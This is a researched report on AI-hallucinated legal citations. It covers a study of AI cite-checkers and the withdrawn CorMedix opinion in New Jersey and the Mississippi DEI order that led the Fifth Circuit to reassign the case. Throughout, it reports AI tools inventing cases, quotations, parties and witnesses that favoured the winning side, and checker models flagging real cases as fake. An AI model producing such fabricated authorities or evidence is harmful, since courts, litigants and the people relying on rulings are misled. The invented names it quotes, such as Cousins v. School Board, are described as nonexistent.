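*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) describes this misreading as an intrinsic hallucination, in which a model has the authoritative document but still distorts or overgeneralizes it. The model may misstate what a case decided or credit a legal standard to the wrong authority. Models can make errors even on much simpler tasks where the prompt contains the answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, its output was 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

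They also say their analysis covers models with search and retrieval. That makes sense, because a search can return nothing useful, and a model that has learned to guess will probably still answer. Retrieval therefore changes the number of errors and also makes a larger share of them involve real cases. Those errors look right to anyone who checks only that the case exists.

### Which errors a citation checker can find

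Liu and colleagues collected examples of false citations from real court filings. The clearest example of invented facts about the case itself comes from a Mississippi order, which Robinson (2026) describes in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*.

| Error | Example | What exposes it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | A plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case | Looking up the citation | Liu and colleagues |
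| Real case, false quotation | A plaintiff in Colorado quoted Chambers v. NASCO, a Supreme Court decision, for words it does not contain | Searching the decision's text | Liu and colleagues |
| Real case, misstated holding or outcome | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited Blackwell v. Eskin for a rule about defamation that the case does not discuss | Reading the decision | Liu and colleagues |
| Invented parties, witnesses or record facts | The Mississippi order cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record | Comparing the order with the docket and evidence | Robinson |

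One document can contain several kinds of error. In July 2025, a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an opinion after a lawyer's letter said it contained false quotations and misstated the outcomes or holdings of three real cases, including Dang v. Amarin Corp., according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*.

Models make the same mistakes with statutes. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of AI legal agents, gives the example of a citation to article 1300 of a civil code that has only 1,260 articles. In another example, the model cites a real article on married couples' joint property as if it governed their joint debts. Anyone who knows the length of the code can reject article 1300, but someone has to read the article on joint property to catch the second mistake.

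Ordinary cite-checking software handles the first row of the table well because looking up a volume and page is mechanical. It can also show when the name and page number belong to different cases. Matching a quotation is nearly as mechanical if the software has the full text. Deciding whether a case supports a proposition requires understanding both, which until recently only a person could do.

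Liu and colleagues tested whether AI can now find errors in legal text. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 AI-written statements of case holdings. They then had several models look for the errors in a test portion of this material, with the ability to search a legal database and the web and read the decisions they found.

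OpenAI's GPT-5 caught the most errors, 84.4% of them. It found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references, largely because free databases often lack page numbers. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Opus 4.8 model, had fewer false alarms, with 76.1% of its flags correct, but it missed more than a third of the errors. A clerk who used either system would still have had to read the flagged cases to see which warnings were real, and would have had no warning about some of the errors. Both companies have since released stronger models.

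Checkers can also mistake a real case for a fake one. The test included 132 correct citations that a search of CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, did not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 65.9% of these as hallucinations, and GPT-5 labeled 25.0% that way. Chambers have less trouble with this problem because they can use Westlaw or Lexis, which cover more cases.

None of these checks would have found the four people in the Mississippi order, because a tool that looks up cases does not check witnesses. To find them, someone had to know the record or go back to it. Even the easiest check works only if someone does it. Robinson reports that the corrected version of that order still cited a case that does not exist.

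### When the error starts in chambers

An invented citation can get into a court's order when a clerk or intern uses an AI tool for research or drafting and includes its output in a draft. The judge's rules about AI should be the first safeguard. Judge Rodriguez, for example, requires his staff to get his approval for any new AI tool and to check AI-generated content in Westlaw or Lexis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

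A rule against using AI does little if staff break it without telling anyone. Neals (2025), the New Jersey judge, explained his withdrawn opinion in a letter to the Administrative Office of the US Courts. He wrote that he had prohibited generative AI for legal research and drafting but had told his staff this only verbally, and that an intern had used ChatGPT without disclosing it.

The person who used the tool should then open every source. But people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, which psychologists call automation bias, and legal citations make this more likely. A clerk may trust a complete citation out of habit, because until recently it was good evidence that the writer had found the case. Few people would bother to make up a volume and page number. Liu and colleagues note that fabrications happened before language models but were rare.

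The evidence that lawyers over-trust AI is strong but indirect. Liu and colleagues counted more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number kept growing after courts began punishing people for them. Some of the lawyers responsible told judges they hadn't had time to check. The count leaves out everyone who used AI and did check, so it can't show how common the failure is. It also doesn't measure what law clerks do, though they have the same training as the lawyers and often the same deadlines.

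Next, someone in chambers reviews the draft and checks its citations before the judge issues it. Neals wrote that every draft in his chambers normally goes through several levels of review, but that his chambers had docketed an early draft by mistake. Wingate (2025), the Mississippi judge, gave almost the same explanation for an order that a clerk had drafted with help from Perplexity. If both accounts are right, neither draft went through this review before it was docketed. Even a chambers with a careful review process can issue an order with invented citations if nothing stops an unreviewed draft from reaching the docket.

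The judge is the last person to read a draft before it becomes an order, and mostly wants to know whether the reasoning works and the result is right. If a false citation supports a proposition the judge already believes, the judge sees nothing in the text that would prompt a check of the source. This is a particular risk when the judge has decided the case first and asked for a draft to match.

The parties don't see the draft, so they can object only once the ruling is public. In both 2025 cases, lawyers for one side found the errors after the court had issued its ruling.

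### Why judges may not know what their staff use

A judge who knows that AI wrote a passage can ask for every source behind it, but judges often don't know. Jaitley and colleagues asked judges about AI use by their clerks and other staff. They call this "proxy reporting", because one person answers for another, and warn that the answers may overstate or understate how much staff use AI. Even judges who know that their staff use AI may not know which tool they use or what they use it for. The judge whose clerk tried an AI tool and got mostly fake cases didn't know which tool it was.

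A judge may not notice when staff start using AI, because the judge can't tell from finished text how someone produced it. One respondent wrote, "I am the only one with official access to AI tools", but anyone with a phone can open ChatGPT without official access. The survey also found that judges who use AI for a task tend to report that their staff do too. They may share a way of working, or some judges may assume their staff work as they do.

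Age differences probably widen the gap. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in San Diego who trains other judges to use AI, told Bloomberg Government that chambers now take in law students who learned to write with generative AI and may think it is fine to use it there. These students might not think they need to disclose it.

Judges and staff may also disagree about what counts as AI. Neals distinguished drafting with generative AI from using common research tools, whose AI features he called "unavoidable". His cite-checking software also uses AI, and he tells his clerks to verify its results. So a clerk who relies on a Westlaw summary may believe that a "no AI" rule doesn't cover it, even if the judge disagrees.

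### When a party supplies the error

A false citation can also enter a ruling when nobody in chambers has used AI. A lawyer or an unrepresented litigant files a brief containing the citation, and the judge repeats it in an opinion. Or one side submits a proposed order, a draft ruling for the judge to sign, and the judge adopts it with the false citation still in it.

Lawyers have a duty to check what they file. People without a lawyer have to be accurate too, but they often don't know that AI can invent cases, and many can't afford the databases they would need to check. Liu and colleagues contrast this with Canada, where one tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search" of a free national database. The United States has no free national database with complete coverage.

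If the filer doesn't check the citations, the opposing side has a strong reason to. This check works best when both sides have lawyers with time and money. It fails if the opponent has no lawyer, doesn't respond, or reads the brief without looking up its cases. The surveyed judge who handled 3,500 to 5,500 cases at a time depended on it.

The reason is that caseload, which leaves the judge between 22 and 34 minutes a year for each pending case, assuming 2,000 working hours. Many of those cases need little attention in a given year, and clerks do much of the reading, but checking a single brief can take far more than 34 minutes. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations. They also found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations into each document than the oldest ones did and cite less famous cases, which a judge has to look up because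 they are harder to recognize from memory.

Proposed orders carry an extra risk because they are already written in the court's voice. A judge who agrees with the result may edit the wording and sign. According to the Georgia Supreme Court's opinion in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (FindLaw), a prosecutor in a murder case used AI to draft a proposed order and did not verify its citations, and the trial court's order repeated false ones. The news site Law & Crime reported that the draft had 37 pages and the signed order had 33, so the text had changed but the false citations remained. The supreme court urged trial judges to keep in mind, when reviewing proposed orders, that AI may have written them.

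An AI tool in chambers can also pass along a party's error. Suppose a clerk uploads both sides' briefs and asks for a summary of the arguments. If one brief cites an invented case, an accurate summary will include it, even though the tool hallucinated nothing. The summary's link will lead to the page of the brief where the citation appears, so a clerk who checks only the link will have confirmed only that the party cited the case.

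## Why did a New Jersey federal judge withdraw a securities opinion in July 2025?

Judge Julien Xavier Neals withdrew his opinion in In re CorMedix Inc. Securities Litigation on 23 July 2025. The day before, a defense lawyer had written to him, saying the opinion contained false quotations and misreported the results of three cases. Neals issued a corrected opinion with the same result on 19 August. In October he explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT to research the case.

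### What the investors alleged

CorMedix is a New Jersey drug company. Its main product, DefenCath, is a solution that goes into catheters between uses to prevent infections. The lawsuit, which began in 2021, accuses the company and six executives of misleading investors about whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would approve the drug.

Neals (2025) summarized the allegations in his corrected opinion. CorMedix had picked a Spanish company, ROVI, to manufacture DefenCath, and in 2018 it hired someone to audit ROVI. In a report, the auditor advised against using ROVI and predicted that it would never pass an FDA inspection. The investors say CorMedix kept the report to itself and told the market that approval was on track. The FDA rejected the drug in February 2021 and again in August 2022, both times citing problems at ROVI. CorMedix's stock fell about 54% on news of the first rejection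 and about 57% after the second.

CorMedix had filed a motion to dismiss, which asks a judge to end a case early because the complaint would fail even if every fact in it were true. No court had decided whether the executives misled anyone. In a securities fraud case, the complaint must show scienter, meaning the defendants intended to deceive investors or were reckless about it. A 1995 federal law makes this harder than in most lawsuits, because the alleged facts must support a "strong inference" of scienter that is at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Most of the errors in Neals's opinion concerned scienter.

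The two sides finished filing their briefs on the motion in August 2024. On 30 June 2025, Neals's chambers docketed an opinion and an order denying the motion, which allowed the case to continue. A week later, Grabar Law Office (2025) used the ruling in an advertisement telling CorMedix shareholders that the court had found the allegations of misrepresentation, scienter and resulting losses adequate.

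### How lawyers found the errors

Lawyers in a different case may have noticed the errors first. ABA Journal reported that investors suing another drug company had sent their own judge a notice of supplemental authority, citing the CorMedix opinion as a helpful new decision. Lawyers from the firm Cooley pointed out some of the errors, and the investors' lawyers told Bloomberg Law that they would withdraw the notice.

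The ABA Journal did not name that case, but it was almost certainly In re Outlook Therapeutics, another class action in the New Jersey federal court. Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for CorMedix, wrote to Neals on 22 July that "these and related issues" had come up in Outlook and that the parties were filing briefs about them. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a database of AI errors in court cases, told The Washington Times (2025) that the New Jersey errors were discovered when lawyers tried to cite the opinion elsewhere. It is unclear whether Lichtman learned of them that way or found them himself.

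In his letter, Lichtman did not ask Neals to reconsider the ruling, and he left the court to decide whether to amend the opinion or do something else. He also did not mention AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* (2025).

Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, after it had been on the docket for 23 days. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion "After Lawyers Complained That [It] Contained … Made-Up Quotes* (2025) reproduces his short order. He acknowledged Lichtman's letter, wrote that the opinion and order "were entered in error", and told the clerk to remove both from the docket. He did not describe the errors. His order did not cover the separate docket entry for Lichtman's letter, which had a copy of the opinion attached.

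### What the opinion got wrong

All three misreported cases are real, and the investors lost each one. ABA Journal relied on Lichtman's letter both for what the June opinion said about each case and for the correction.

| Case | June opinion's version | Actual decision | Use in Neals's August opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang v. Amarin Corp. | The court applied the "core operations doctrine", under which executives probably know about problems with a key product | The court dismissed the complaint and rejected the investors' arguments under the doctrine | Example of executives' departures that did not show scienter |
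| In re Intelligroup | Executives made actionable misstatements by certifying company reports despite knowing of serious control failures | The court dismissed the suit and did not infer knowledge from the certifications | Source of a strict test for when certifications show scienter |
| Stichting Pensioenfonds v. Verizon | A New York federal court held in 2021 that access to internal emails and memos supported scienter | Apparently a 2025 New Jersey decision that dismissed the complaint and did not discuss emails or memos | Example of a case in which the core operations doctrine did not apply |

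Each mistake made a case that investors had lost look like a precedent in their favor. A chatbot could easily produce this pattern if someone asked it for cases supporting a conclusion, but nobody has published what the intern typed. Anyone who looked up the Verizon case should have seen that the court and year were wrong, but finding the mistakes in the other two probably required reading the decisions.

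Lichtman also listed five quotations that do not appear in the decisions cited for them. One was "The absence of insider trading is not dispositive." The CorMedix executives had not sold stock during the period at issue, which suggests that they were not trying to profit from a fraud. In August, Neals cited a real decision in which the court agreed that the absence of sales does not settle the question, but added that courts have consistently weighed it against scienter, or intent to defraud. The invented quotation left out this second point, an omission that helped the investors.

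Another false quotation made it appear that a court had treated a product's importance to a company's finances as support for scienter. The August opinion explains that, under the actual rule, such importance cannot establish scienter on its own, and investors must also point to specific information that reached management.

The attribution of a third quotation, "classic evidence of scienter", was false, but the legal point was sound. In August, Neals used the same words without quotation marks to describe a 2002 appeals court decision about executives who had access to facts that contradicted their public statements.

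The most troubling errors were in quotations attributed to the defendants. Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, repeated the quotations in a letter to Neals. According to the June opinion, chief executive Joseph Todisco had publicly stated that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". The opinion also quoted October 2019 company statements claiming "all necessary controls and processes" for approval. Lichtman wrote that the investors had never alleged either statement and that neither appeared in the sources cited.

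The real allegations were less clear-cut. In October 2019, CorMedix announced that the FDA "was supportive of" its proposed manufacturing program. In 2022, someone at a conference asked Todisco whether the company had addressed all the FDA's questions appropriately, and he answered "yes, yes". Investors can argue that this answer was misleading, but it is weaker evidence than an announcement that every manufacturing problem was solved. In a fraud case, the defendants' statements are the alleged wrongdoing, so inventing a quotation amounts to inventing evidence against them.

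### How the errors could have spread

District judges do not have to follow each other's decisions, but they often find them persuasive. The CorMedix opinion would have been especially useful in Outlook because it was new, came from the same court, and involved a drug company accused of similar conduct.

If the Outlook judge had relied on the CorMedix opinion for its account of Intelligroup, the citation to CorMedix would have been accurate. A clerk checking it would have found a real opinion by a federal judge that supported the proposition. The clerk would have had to read Intelligroup as well to discover the mistake. Each later ruling that cited the one before it would have added another step to the check.

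The errors reached the briefs in the Outlook case in about three weeks, but they apparently went no further, since the investors' lawyers said they would withdraw their notice. Charlotin told The Washington Times that, in terms of damage to the system, "it is immensely worse when a judge does it" than when a lawyer does.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* recommends that litigants check any decision against them for hallucinations, which costs less than an appeal. This is sensible advice for a company with a large law firm, but it would not have protected the Outlook defendants, who were not parties to CorMedix, unless their own lawyers had read the opinion's sources.

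### Whether the errors changed the result

In his 60-page corrected opinion, Neals again denied the motion to dismiss. He reached the same conclusions on misrepresentation, scienter and losses that Grabar had reported from the June version.

The finding of scienter now rests mainly on the audit, which two former employees described in detail. One said the report was on an internal shared drive. Neals reasoned that executives who had access to the report and still assured investors that manufacturing was under control were at least reckless. He also relied on their public claims of expertise and on DefenCath's importance to the company, and none of his reasons depends on the three misreported cases.

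Correcting the errors seems to have changed some of the reasoning. The June opinion described false certifications as "false statements in their own right", another phrase that does not appear in the case it cited. In August, Neals cited a decision holding that such certifications are not actionable by themselves, and he gave them "minimal weight" as evidence of scienter. He treated the lack of stock sales as neutral and found that the retirement of two executives did not help the investors. He still ruled for the investors after conceding these points to CorMedix, which is good evidence that the errors did not decide the motion.

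It isn't conclusive, because the judge was reconsidering his own result, and reversing it would have meant admitting that the errors had mattered. He later said the June opinion was an early draft, which also leaves open whether he had made up his mind when it was docketed.

The corrected opinion also contains at least one error. One page names Khoso Baluch, a former chief executive, and Matthew David, the finance chief, as the signers of the certifications, but the next page names Baluch and a different executive. This looks like an ordinary human mistake and has little bearing on the ruling.

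Neals mentioned the withdrawn opinion only in a footnote in the new opinion, where he wrote that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". Grassley missed the footnote and complained that the new opinion did not mention the old one, though he was right that it did not mention the errors.

### How Neals explained the errors

Neals's chambers at first declined to comment. According to PYMNTS, an unnamed source told Reuters that a draft containing research a temporary assistant had done with AI went onto the docket before anyone had reviewed it. According to the same report, the chambers had a strict policy against unauthorized AI use.

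Neals confirmed most of this in his 20 October letter to the Administrative Office, which responded to Grassley's questions. The temporary assistant was the law school intern. Neals wrote that the intern had acted "without authorization, without disclosure", and against both his own policy and the law school's. The school told him after the incident that it strictly prohibited students from using generative AI in their internships. He did not name the student or the school. He also wrote that the intern had no access to sealed or confidential case information, and that he had taken "immediate and appropriate action" over the intern's conduct, but did not specify the action.

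By the judge's account, he had verbally banned AI research and drafting before the error and put the ban in writing afterwards, although Bloomberg Government's article on the letter gives the impression that he banned AI in response to the error. The written policy applies to all law clerks and interns until the Administrative Office adopts permanent rules. He also strengthened his process for reviewing opinions.

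A summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes the written policy as a ban on using AI to draft opinions or orders. This description does not mention research, which the intern used ChatGPT for. Neals's letter describes the policy without quoting it, so it is unclear how the policy treats the AI features in Westlaw and similar tools, which he considers unavoidable.

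Neals defended removing the opinion from the docket by saying that people, including those without lawyers, might otherwise cite or rely on it. The clerk's office kept a copy. The concern was reasonable given what had happened in Outlook, but a notice at the top of the opinion could have warned readers while leaving the errors open to inspection.

Neals's explanation accounts for the misreported cases better than for the invented statements by CorMedix. Legal research produces cases, whereas quotations from executives should come from the complaint or the company's public statements. The intern may also have asked ChatGPT about the company, or ChatGPT may have produced the quotations in answers about the law. Neals did not explain where the quotations came from, who turned the research into a draft, or how that draft and a matching order reached the docket. He called the release "human error",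 and nobody in his chambers appears to have noticed it until Lichtman wrote 22 days later.

David Kemp, who teaches generative AI at Rutgers Law School, told Bloomberg Government that barring interns from using AI was a "knee-jerk reaction" and that schools should teach them when and how to use it. Austen Parrish, president of the Association of American Law Schools, said that more schools were adopting flexible policies that let employers decide. An intern from one of those schools would not be subject to a school ban and would depend entirely on the judge for instructions.

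## How did errors in a Mississippi order lead an appeals court to reassign the case?

On 23 July 2025, the day Neals withdrew his opinion, the federal court in southern Mississippi replaced an order that Judge Henry Wingate had issued three days earlier. The original order named plaintiffs who were not part of the lawsuit and cited witnesses who may not exist. Wingate removed it from the docket, called its errors "clerical", and did not explain them until a senator asked. On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reassigned the case to a different judge.

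The state appealed an injunction that Wingate issued in August 2025, not the July order with the invented parties. Nobody appears to have reported an AI error in the injunction, but the Fifth Circuit still treated the July order as a reason to replace him.

### One lawsuit and three orders

Mississippi's House Bill 1193, passed in April 2025, restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in public schools and universities. According to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026), its main provisions bar schools from requiring diversity training, keeping offices or courses that promote concepts defined in the law, or giving preference based on race or sex in hiring or contracting. A school found to have broken the law twice loses state funds until it complies if it did not correct the first violation within 30 days.

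In June 2025, a group of teachers, professors, students, parents and organizations sued the state's attorney general, Lynn Fitch, in a case called Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch. The plaintiffs said the law was too vague to follow and violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They asked Wingate for a preliminary injunction, which required them to show, among other things, that they would probably win and would suffer irreparable harm if the law applied before the case was decided.

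The injunction hearing was due on 23 July, but some of the plaintiffs' lawyers and witnesses could not attend, so Wingate moved it to 5 August at their request, Harrison reported in the Mississippi Free Press. On Sunday 20 July, Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which put the law on hold until the hearing. He was then 78 and had been a federal judge since President Reagan nominated him in 1985.

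| Order | Date | What it did | Faults the Fifth Circuit found | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original restraining order | 20 July 2025 | Put the law on hold | Invented parties, witnesses, facts and quotations | The court removed it from the docket on 23 July |
| Corrected restraining order | Signed 22 July, stamped 20 July | Kept the law on hold | A nonexistent case | The injunction took its place |
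| Preliminary injunction | 18 August 2025 | Blocked parts of the law until a final ruling | Misreadings of the law | The Fifth Circuit vacated it on 22 October 2026 |

News reports have often treated these orders as one. A Magnolia Tribune article in the Star Herald introduces the injunction and then mentions Wingate's "use of AI to draft the order", as if that order were the injunction. The headline of *‘Botch job’* (2026), from The College Fix, a conservative site that covers universities, puts a "ruling riddled with AI errors" next to the news that the ban could take effect. A reader could easily conclude that the appeals court had struck down a ruling written by AI.

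### What the July order got wrong

According to the Fifth Circuit's opinion, the original restraining order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case. Arrington identifies several, including the group Mississippi Votes, the Mississippi Library Association, the Black Student Union at Jackson State University and the state's chapters of the sorority Delta Sigma Theta. All are real organizations, which would have made the list look believable to someone who had not read the complaint. The order also listed the commissioner of higher education and the state superintendent of education as defendants, although nobody had sued them in those roles.

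Four phrases that the order presented as quotations from House Bill 1193 are not in the law. Two are "institutional bias" and "critical race theory". The other two, "race or sex scapegoating" and "race or sex stereotyping", are defined terms in President Trump's 2020 executive order on diversity training. Several states later used that executive order as a template. All four phrases often appear in texts about laws like Mississippi's, so a language model could plausibly have produced them from its training data.

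The invented evidence was more serious. The order cited declarations (written statements made under penalty of perjury) from four people who "do not appear in the record at all and may not even exist", as Robinson quotes the opinion. It also said the law had already led three universities to cancel DEI programs. In a motion described in ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*, the state also objected to the order's claim that Jackson State had told faculty not to discuss gender theory or systemic racism in history. Neither the complaint nor the evidence supported that claim.

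These claims made the law seem to be causing harm already. Plaintiffs must prove harm, among other things, to get a restraining order, so the false statements were directly relevant to whether Wingate should have granted it. They all favored the side that won, like the misreported cases in the CorMedix opinion.

The order also cited a nonexistent case, Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk, as a 1974 decision of the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states.

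### How the original order left the docket

The state's lawyers found most of the errors within two days. On Tuesday 22 July they filed a motion to clarify the order, which the plaintiffs did not oppose. Wingate signed a corrected version that day, and on Wednesday the court replaced the original on the docket with the new version, which carried a 20 July filing stamp.

Two reporters at the news site Mississippi Today made the errors public the following Monday. Their article, *AI ruling?* (Vance and Bose, 2025), quoted an unnamed official in the attorney general's office as saying, "Our attorneys have never seen anything like this". The reporters repeatedly asked Wingate whether he or his staff had used AI and got no reply. They also could not find Cousins, which the corrected order still cited.

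Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami who studies AI's effects on the legal system, told Vance and Bose (2025), in *Did federal judge use AI to write order?*, that she was reluctant to blame AI. The mistakes about basic facts in the case puzzled her, and she thought that "we will probably never know what happened, unless an appellate court demands it". Ben Cooper, a law professor at the University of Mississippi, was more confident that AI was involved, though he could not prove it. He said details that sound real but aren't are "the hallmark of somebody in the judge's chambers using AI".

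The state then asked Wingate to put the original order back on the docket and explain the errors. Its lawyers expected the case to reach the Fifth Circuit and argued that the appeals judges would need a complete record of every order. Wingate refused on 1 August, writing that "no further explanation is warranted".

Wingate relied on Rule 60(a) of the federal rules for civil cases, which lets a court correct "clerical mistakes" and errors from "oversight or omission". The Fifth Circuit allows such corrections when they do not change the substance of a ruling. Wingate said his correction met that condition, and he noted that neither side had asked him to change or lift the restraining order.

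The argument is reasonably convincing about one part of what happened. If the court meant to file one document and filed another, the mistake is close to clerical, and Rule 60(a) is a sensible way to fix it. Keeping the 20 July date also has an innocent explanation, since the law had been on hold from that day and a correction under the rule does not create a new order.

The term "clerical mistake" doesn't fit the errors in the order's contents well. A clerical mistake is normally something like a wrong date or a transposed number, where everyone can see what the court meant. Removing four witnesses and the reported effects on three universities takes away evidence for the ruling. The state's decision not to ask the court to lift the restraining order also proves little, because the injunction hearing was only two weeks away.

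In an October letter to the Administrative Office, Wingate defended calling the errors "clerical". He wrote that he meant his chambers had failed to confirm certain information, and that the "core legal reasoning" and the result were sound. This claim was narrower than the one in his August order, and by making it he conceded that someone should have checked facts.

Wingate also wrote in the letter that he had removed the original because he thought leaving a flawed opinion on the record would cause confusion, and he did not want anyone, including people without lawyers, to cite it. Neals gave much the same reason in New Jersey. Wingate added that no policy requires judges to mark an opinion as corrected, and that his court had noted on the docket that a new order had replaced the old one. With the original removed, readers could not see what had changed.

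One copy of the original order remained public because the state had attached it as an exhibit to a later motion, which Wingate mentioned in his letter. In a footnote, the Fifth Circuit said it was "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" that the state had done so. Otherwise, the appeals judges would have had to get the original from the clerk's office, which kept a copy, or rely on descriptions of it.

### Wingate's account of the draft

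In a letter dated 21 October 2025 answering questions from Senator Grassley, Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket, and had not entered any sealed or confidential material. He said the document filed on 20 July was an early draft that had skipped his chambers' usual multi-stage review, which includes cite-checking software. He attributed the errors to "a lapse in human oversight".

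Wingate's account explains why nobody caught the errors, but parts of it are hard to reconcile with the order. A summary of the docket should have named the right parties, because a complaint lists them at the start. Perplexity, which searches the web, may have used news stories about the law and its opponents instead of the court filings, most of which are behind a paywall. Wingate did not say what the clerk typed or what the tool produced.

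He also described the mistake as posting a draft "instead of a final one". If a reviewed version had existed on 20 July, the court could have posted it as soon as the state complained. The replacement it posted was signed on 22 July, which suggests that someone revised the order after reading the state's motion.

The nonexistent case, Cousins, is stronger evidence against his explanation because the corrected order still cited it. Either that order also skipped the usual review, or the review missed an error that cite-checking software finds easily. The state's motion listed errors about the parties, evidence and statute, and chambers may have corrected only those.

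Wingate wrote to the Administrative Office almost three months after Vance and Bose questioned the citation, but his letter does not mention it. He did write that it was "my job to ensure the veracity of all cases cited" in his opinions and orders. He also twice gave the wrong year in the lawsuit's case number, an ordinary mistake unrelated to AI.

Wingate said he had taken "appropriate action" over the clerk's conduct but did not say what it was. Under his new rules, a second law clerk independently reviews every draft before he sees it, and the final draft comes with copies of all cited cases printed from Westlaw.

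### The argument in New Orleans

Meanwhile, Wingate had granted the preliminary injunction. U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi's *Order* (2025) is 22 pages long and opens with his finding that the law is "at odds with the First Amendment". According to the Mississippi Free Press, he called the challenged parts unconstitutionally vague and said they failed to treat different viewpoints equally. The plaintiffs' lawyers presented the injunction as a continuation of the July ruling in Mississippi Center for Justice's *Federal Court Extends Order Blocking Mississippi’s Anti-DEI Law, House Bill 1193* (2025). But it was a separate order with its own reasons, issued after a hearing.

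The state appealed the injunction. On 21 August 2026, ten days before the oral argument, the Fifth Circuit's clerk told both sides by letter to be ready to discuss whether the AI errors were reason to assign a new judge. *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) covers both the letter and the hearing.

Anthony Shults, the state's deputy solicitor general, supported assigning a new judge. His complaint was partly about AI and partly about the court's response to the errors. The Star Herald quotes him as objecting that the court had called them "merely clerical" and had not answered the state's request for an explanation.

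Rob McDuff, who represented the plaintiffs, agreed that the errors were serious but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate" to grant the restraining order. He argued that Wingate had made his decision before anyone used AI to write it up, so the errors should not affect the appeal.

Judges who use AI for drafting gave the Washington Post the same defense. It has some support here, because Wingate reached the same result in the corrected order and in the injunction. But both came after the first ruling, so they show only that he stood by his decision. He did not say in his letter when he decided or what he had read by then.

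One of the appeals judges questioned whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. Even a judge who has already decided has to give reasons, and a losing party can only challenge the written ones. If some of those reasons rest on invented evidence, the party can't tell whether the real ones would have been enough.

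### Why the court chose a new judge

All three appeals judges voted to vacate the injunction and reassign the case. Judge Jerry Smith, another Reagan appointee, wrote the opinion, and Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined it. They called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" and accused Wingate of issuing "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". Law360's *'Grave Errors'* takes its title from another phrase in the opinion, "extraordinarily grave errors".

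Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the last paragraph, which contains the result, so only two of the three judges endorsed the harsh language. In a three-sentence statement about the law's future, she said she wanted the new judge to make sure that teachers could still teach students not to discriminate, as set out in Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination.

Appeals courts usually send a case back to the same judge, even after finding serious mistakes. The Fifth Circuit considers reassignment an extraordinary step and rarely takes it. To decide whether to reassign a case, it uses two tests it set out in Miller v. Sam Houston State University (2021), where it also replaced a district judge.

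Under the stricter test, the court considers whether the judge would have substantial difficulty setting aside views that the appeals court has rejected, whether a new judge would help preserve the appearance of justice, and whether reassignment would waste more effort than the gain in fairness justifies. Under the more lenient test, it considers whether a reasonable observer might question the judge's impartiality. The panel found that Wingate's case met both tests.

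The third part of the stricter test was probably the easiest to meet. Both sides were still collecting evidence, so a new judge would have relatively little to redo. The first part mattered more than usual because the case was heading for a bench trial. Wingate, who had signed an order describing invented effects of the law, would have had to determine its actual effects himself, without a jury.

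Both tests consider appearances, so Wingate's handling of the errors is relevant to each. According to the Fifth Circuit, his court replaced the original order without explanation and gave the new one an earlier date. Wingate then refused the state's request to restore the original. An observer on the state's side could reasonably wonder whether he was protecting himself, even if his real motive was to avoid confusion.

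The case for bias is weaker. Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda". But a clerk's unchecked draft is mainly evidence of carelessness, and a judge who misreads a statute has usually just made a mistake. Wingate had also admitted the AI errors and changed his procedures a year before the ruling, which was some reason to leave the case with him.

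The remark about an "AI agent" also doesn't distinguish between the two main orders. Wingate acknowledged AI use only for the July restraining order. If he and his staff wrote the injunction without AI, its legal mistakes are their own.

In CorMedix, the New Jersey case, Neals also took an erroneous opinion off the docket and said little about it until October. But the defendants had no similar chance to ask a higher court for a new judge, because he had denied a motion to dismiss. A losing party usually can't appeal that kind of order until the case is over, but can appeal a preliminary injunction at once.

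### The legal mistakes in the injunction

The Fifth Circuit also objected to the injunction for reasons that didn't depend on the use of AI, saying that Wingate had misread Supreme Court decisions. The state had argued that he skipped the analysis needed for a facial challenge, in which plaintiffs attack a law as a whole instead of its use against them. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court said that a judge hearing such a challenge on free-speech grounds must look at the law's full range of uses and weigh the unconstitutional ones against the rest.

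The panel also read House Bill 1193 more narrowly than the plaintiffs had. At the hearing, McDuff had asked what "engagement" meant in the law, and whether it barred discussion of race or sex in classes that had covered them for decades. ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the court found that the law does not cover scholarly activities, student activities and groups, or creative engagements. The court said the plaintiffs were mistaken in fearing that the law would ban lessons on the civil rights movement, the Ku Klux Klan and the novel *Of Mice and Men*.

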